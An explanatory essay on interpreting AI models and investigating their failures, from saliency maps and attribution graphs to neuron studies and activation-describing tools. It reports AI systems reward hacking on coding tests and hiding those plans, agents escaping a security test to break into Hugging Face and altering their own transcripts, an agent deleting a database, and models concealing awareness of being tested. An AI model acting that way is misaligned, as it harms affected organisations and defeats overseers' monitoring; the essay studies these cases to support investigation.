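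For a network that takes two pixels as input and computes the score *S* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, the gradient is (3, −2). Another kind of map multiplies the gradient by the brightness of each pixel. If the first pixel is black (0) and the second is white (1), this map is (0, −2), so the first pixel disappears from it. Both maps are correct, but the gradient shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed, while the other map shows how much each pixel contributed to this score.

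In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a simple test for saliency maps. A map that shows what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. The researchers replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, and redrew the maps after each step.

The plain gradient map changed a lot, as did the map from a popular method called GradCAM. But the maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed, even when every weight was random. These maps still showed a neat outline of the bird, although the network could no longer identify it.

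In another test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than guessing on new images. On handwritten digits, some of the maps still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have thought the network was recognising it properly.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps that failed looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and learns nothing. This is a danger in medicine because a map that traces the edge of a broken bone looks like evidence that the network found the break, even though the map might trace the edge of any bone.

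*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the task. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map should highlight that object and not the other. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, so it may be a better method than the 2018 result suggested. But the new test works only because the researchers knew which object mattered, and nobody knows what the correct map looks like for a real X-ray.

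A prediction is hard to explain when two explanation methods disagree about it. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation software at work. Of these, 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a method report that a past bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, while another reported that it counted towards approving it.

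The researchers measured disagreement in several ways, including the share of the most important factors that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = number of factors in both top-*k* lists ÷ *k*

If two methods each list the five most important factors and three appear on both lists, their agreement score is 0.6. The score doesn't reflect the order of the factors or the direction of their effects, so two explanations could score perfectly even if one showed bankruptcy helping the applicant and the other showed it hurting. Popular methods often produced conflicting explanations across four datasets and several kinds of model. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

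A heat map can suggest which part of an image triggered an error. An investigator can then check the suggestion by editing that part and running the network again. The evidence comes from this test. A heat map can't show why the network was disposed to respond as it did.

### The model's own account

Language models can also produce explanations in words, either as written reasoning before they act or as answers to questions afterwards. Researchers can test whether such an explanation is faithful by planting an influence on the model's behaviour and checking whether the explanation includes it.

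In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after worked examples. In one version, the right answer to every example was A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons for it. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations supporting answers that a planted influence had biased, and only one mentioned the influence.

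This design is useful because the researchers introduced the cause themselves and so know what it is. If a model wrongly chooses A on 20% of questions without the pattern and 60% with it, the pattern caused the increase of 40 percentage points, whatever reasons the model gives. An accident investigator rarely starts with such a comparison.

Those models are now very old, but a later experiment showed that training can make a model's account less faithful. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks. It sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to do so. When the researchers penalised it for writing these plans, it stopped writing them but still cheated often. They advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning, because that would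 make it a worse guide to what a model is doing.

Written reasoning can still be useful for catching problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the incident that Hochstein compared to a teammate breaking through internal security. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

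The same incident shows why investigators can't simply trust the record. METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to alter or delete their own transcripts because they believed a program would read and score them. By Henry's account, METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

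Models may also be doing more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, transcripts will contain less of what an investigator needs.

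### Why an apology is weak evidence

After a disaster, people often ask the agent why it acted as it did. Replit's agent, for example, told Lemkin that it had "panicked" when the database queries came back empty, and many readers took this as a confession.

The agent wrote its answer after the deletion and could read the transcript. It could infer a likely explanation from what had happened, as outsiders did when they guessed the reasons of Nisbett and Wilson's participants. It had also learned from human writing, in which people who break things by accident often say that they panicked. A model may be able to draw on some traces of its earlier processing when it answers, but a convincing apology doesn't show that it did.

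An investigator could test this easily by giving the same transcript to an unrelated model and asking it to explain the deletion as if it had been the agent. If that model also gives panic as the reason, an outsider could have guessed everything in the original apology. Asking the agent again in different words would also help, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers about its break-in depended on how investigators phrased the question.

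"Panic" is also not a useful explanation, because nobody knows how to add or remove it, or which other databases it puts at risk. Knowing that the queries came back empty is more useful, because an engineer can rerun the agent with normal results and see whether it still deletes the data. Written accounts are therefore good for finding possible triggers and, when they match the logs, for learning what happened, but they are poor evidence about the agent's disposition.

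### Tracing the steps of a calculation

A more ambitious approach is to trace the model's calculation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They thought its neurons, the network's basic units, were too hard to interpret because a single neuron often seems to have several unrelated functions.

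They therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The substitute had 30 million "features", each of which is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas. For one chosen input, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The substitute doesn't match the model perfectly, so the graph also includes "error nodes", which stand for the part it gets wrong and which nobody can interpret.

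A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by changing values inside that model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph suggested that it first works out "Texas" and then finds the capital. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, though the graph also contained a weaker shortcut of that kind.

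A model's account of how it did a calculation can be very different from what it actually did. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths at once. One estimated that the total was near 92, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the total ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

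The explanation was wrong even though the answer was right and the model had no obvious reason to hide anything. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes. It learned to explain from texts in which people describe the school method, and nothing required its explanation to match the way it adds.

The graph also predicted how the model would behave on a task that doesn't look like addition. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active on an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model changed its predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

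### A graph of a real mistake

Most of these examples concern right answers, but Lindsey and colleagues also traced a made-up answer. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and that these are active by default. When a question mentions a familiar name, other features suppress them and the model answers. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model answer questions about unfamiliar subjects or decline questions about familiar ones.

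In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name but had no information about that person's papers. The familiar name seems to have switched off the default refusal, and the model produced a made-up answer. This explanation gives a review more of what it needs than any heat map could, because it identifies both the trigger, which is the name, and the disposition, which is a mechanism that treats a familiar name as a sign that the model has the facts. It also predicts more errors in questions about well-known people whose work is poorly represented in the model. A similar mechanism might have produced the invented court cases in the New York lawyer's brief, but those came from a different model and nobody has traced the error.

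Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They also warned that the method might well miss the step that mattered for safety, so a search that finds nothing wrong is only slight evidence that a model is safe.

The method is harder to apply to an accident that unfolds over many tokens. Each graph explains one token, and a trained person needs an hour or two to understand it. A coding agent may write thousands of tokens before it deletes a database. If an accident depended on three decisions, and the method had a one-in-four chance of explaining each, independently of the others, it would explain all three in only about one in 64 such accidents. Investigators would also have to know which three tokens to examine. The one-in-four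 estimate dates from March 2025, and newer methods may do better.

Researchers can also find patterns that don't exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested so many points in the brain that a few matched by chance. Méloux and colleagues cite similar results in AI, where heat maps, searches for readable features and even some experiments that change internal values have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to report how uncertain it is.

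### Why a model ranked 9.11 above 9.8

One of the best-known attempts to explain an embarrassing error comes from Transluce, a non-profit research lab. In 2024, many language models said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. Transluce examined this error in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It used software that drew on automatically generated descriptions of all 458,752 of the model's neurons. The software listed the neurons that most influenced the wrong answer and grouped them by topic.

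Some of the groups were about dates, including the September 11 attacks, and others were about Bible verses. This would explain the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8. When Transluce switched off these neurons, the model gave the right answer. Transluce also reported that switching off the Bible neurons improved the model's answers for other pairs of decimals.

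A reader used the same software on another error, according to a comment on *introducing transluce a letter from the founders*. The model's output had been that "berry" contains no letter R. The influential neurons included groups related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader switched them off, the model gave the correct count of two.

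A single corrected answer is weak evidence for these explanations. A question about which of two numbers is larger has only two likely answers, so anything that disturbs the model has a good chance of correcting a wrong answer. For example, a change that made the model always choose the shorter number would correct its answer for 9.8 and 9.11, but the model would get 9.8 and 9.85 wrong.

The other pairs of decimals are better evidence, and further comparisons could test the Bible explanation. If that explanation is right, the model should also rank 9.10 above 9.9. It should make fewer mistakes with 412.8 and 412.11, because no book of the Bible has 412 chapters. If it made just as many, the cause might be another habit, such as reading the numbers as software versions, where 9.11 is also later than 9.8.

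Even a well-tested account of this kind doesn't provide a good repair. Switching off the neurons for Bible verses would presumably make the model worse at answering questions about the Bible. A better remedy is to train the model to use those neurons only when they are relevant, then test it on numbers that weren't in the training data.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Transluce worked directly with neurons when most researchers had given up on them. The usual view was that a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so unrelated concepts end up sharing a neuron. Several groups challenged this view in the autumn of 2026.

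In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative directions separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these directions had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% were not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact figure depends on what counts as one job.

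In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a larger Qwen model, then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with values predicted from the descriptions, which reversed 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

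This is close to the standard for a good explanation, but it applies to neurons rather than errors. The comparison with random text is fairly easy, since a neuron for Colorado will seldom be active on a random passage. Telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be harder. The descriptions also work best when a neuron is strongly active, but a rare error might come from one of its less usual roles. One Colorado neuron in the study, for example, occasionally responds to tornadoes instead.

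Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a calculation through neurons takes about as few parts as tracing it through learned features. If so, researchers could do without the imperfect substitute model.

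Even when the parts of a model can be understood individually, a decision that uses many of them may still be hard to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. Across 23 open models, larger models generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

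If 3% of those 286,000 neurons did something nobody understood, in line with Cammarata's estimate for a different model, more than 8,000 unexplained neurons would be at work on a single token. Most of them probably have little effect on any particular answer. But a disastrous error is by definition unusual, so investigators can't assume that it came from the parts they understand. Another critique, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for those companies' unpublished models.

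Neurons have already proved useful for checking repairs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. The models did badly on the test questions, as intended. But most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, which a check of the models' answers alone would have missed.

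### Putting internal activity into words

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain a network completely. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months, including investigations into why models misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

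*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal values into ordinary sentences. The tool is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of internal values and writes a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the information in the values.

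Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this tool to look for thoughts that the model hadn't written down. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

Descriptions need that confirmation because the training doesn't require them to be true. The reward is for rebuilding the values, and a description could help with this even if it included invented details. It could also report information that the model held but didn't use. If a description mentions a test, investigators still have to suppress whatever represents the test and see whether the model behaves differently. Lindsey says tools of this kind now support monitors that Anthropic uses in its products, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

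Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a small example of the difference between detecting an error and explaining it. Someone asked a small Qwen model for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it answered 95 instead of the correct 88. Researchers averaged the model's internal values over the whole reply and found that the most active feature was connected with wrong answers to number puzzles.

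A monitor could use that feature to flag the reply for checking. But the average includes values from after the model wrote "95", so the feature may only reflect a wrong answer already on the page. It doesn't show that the model represented the answer as wrong before writing it, or why it produced 95. In a review, the feature would help establish what happened, but identifying the trigger and the disposition would need further experiments.

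All methods for examining a model's internals require access to the model, which outside investigators may not get. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in, they couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He concludes that the model seemed impossible to interpret partly because nobody had examined its internals. Even with access, the tools might not have explained the break-in, since most of them still struggle with agents that work for a long time in complicated environments.
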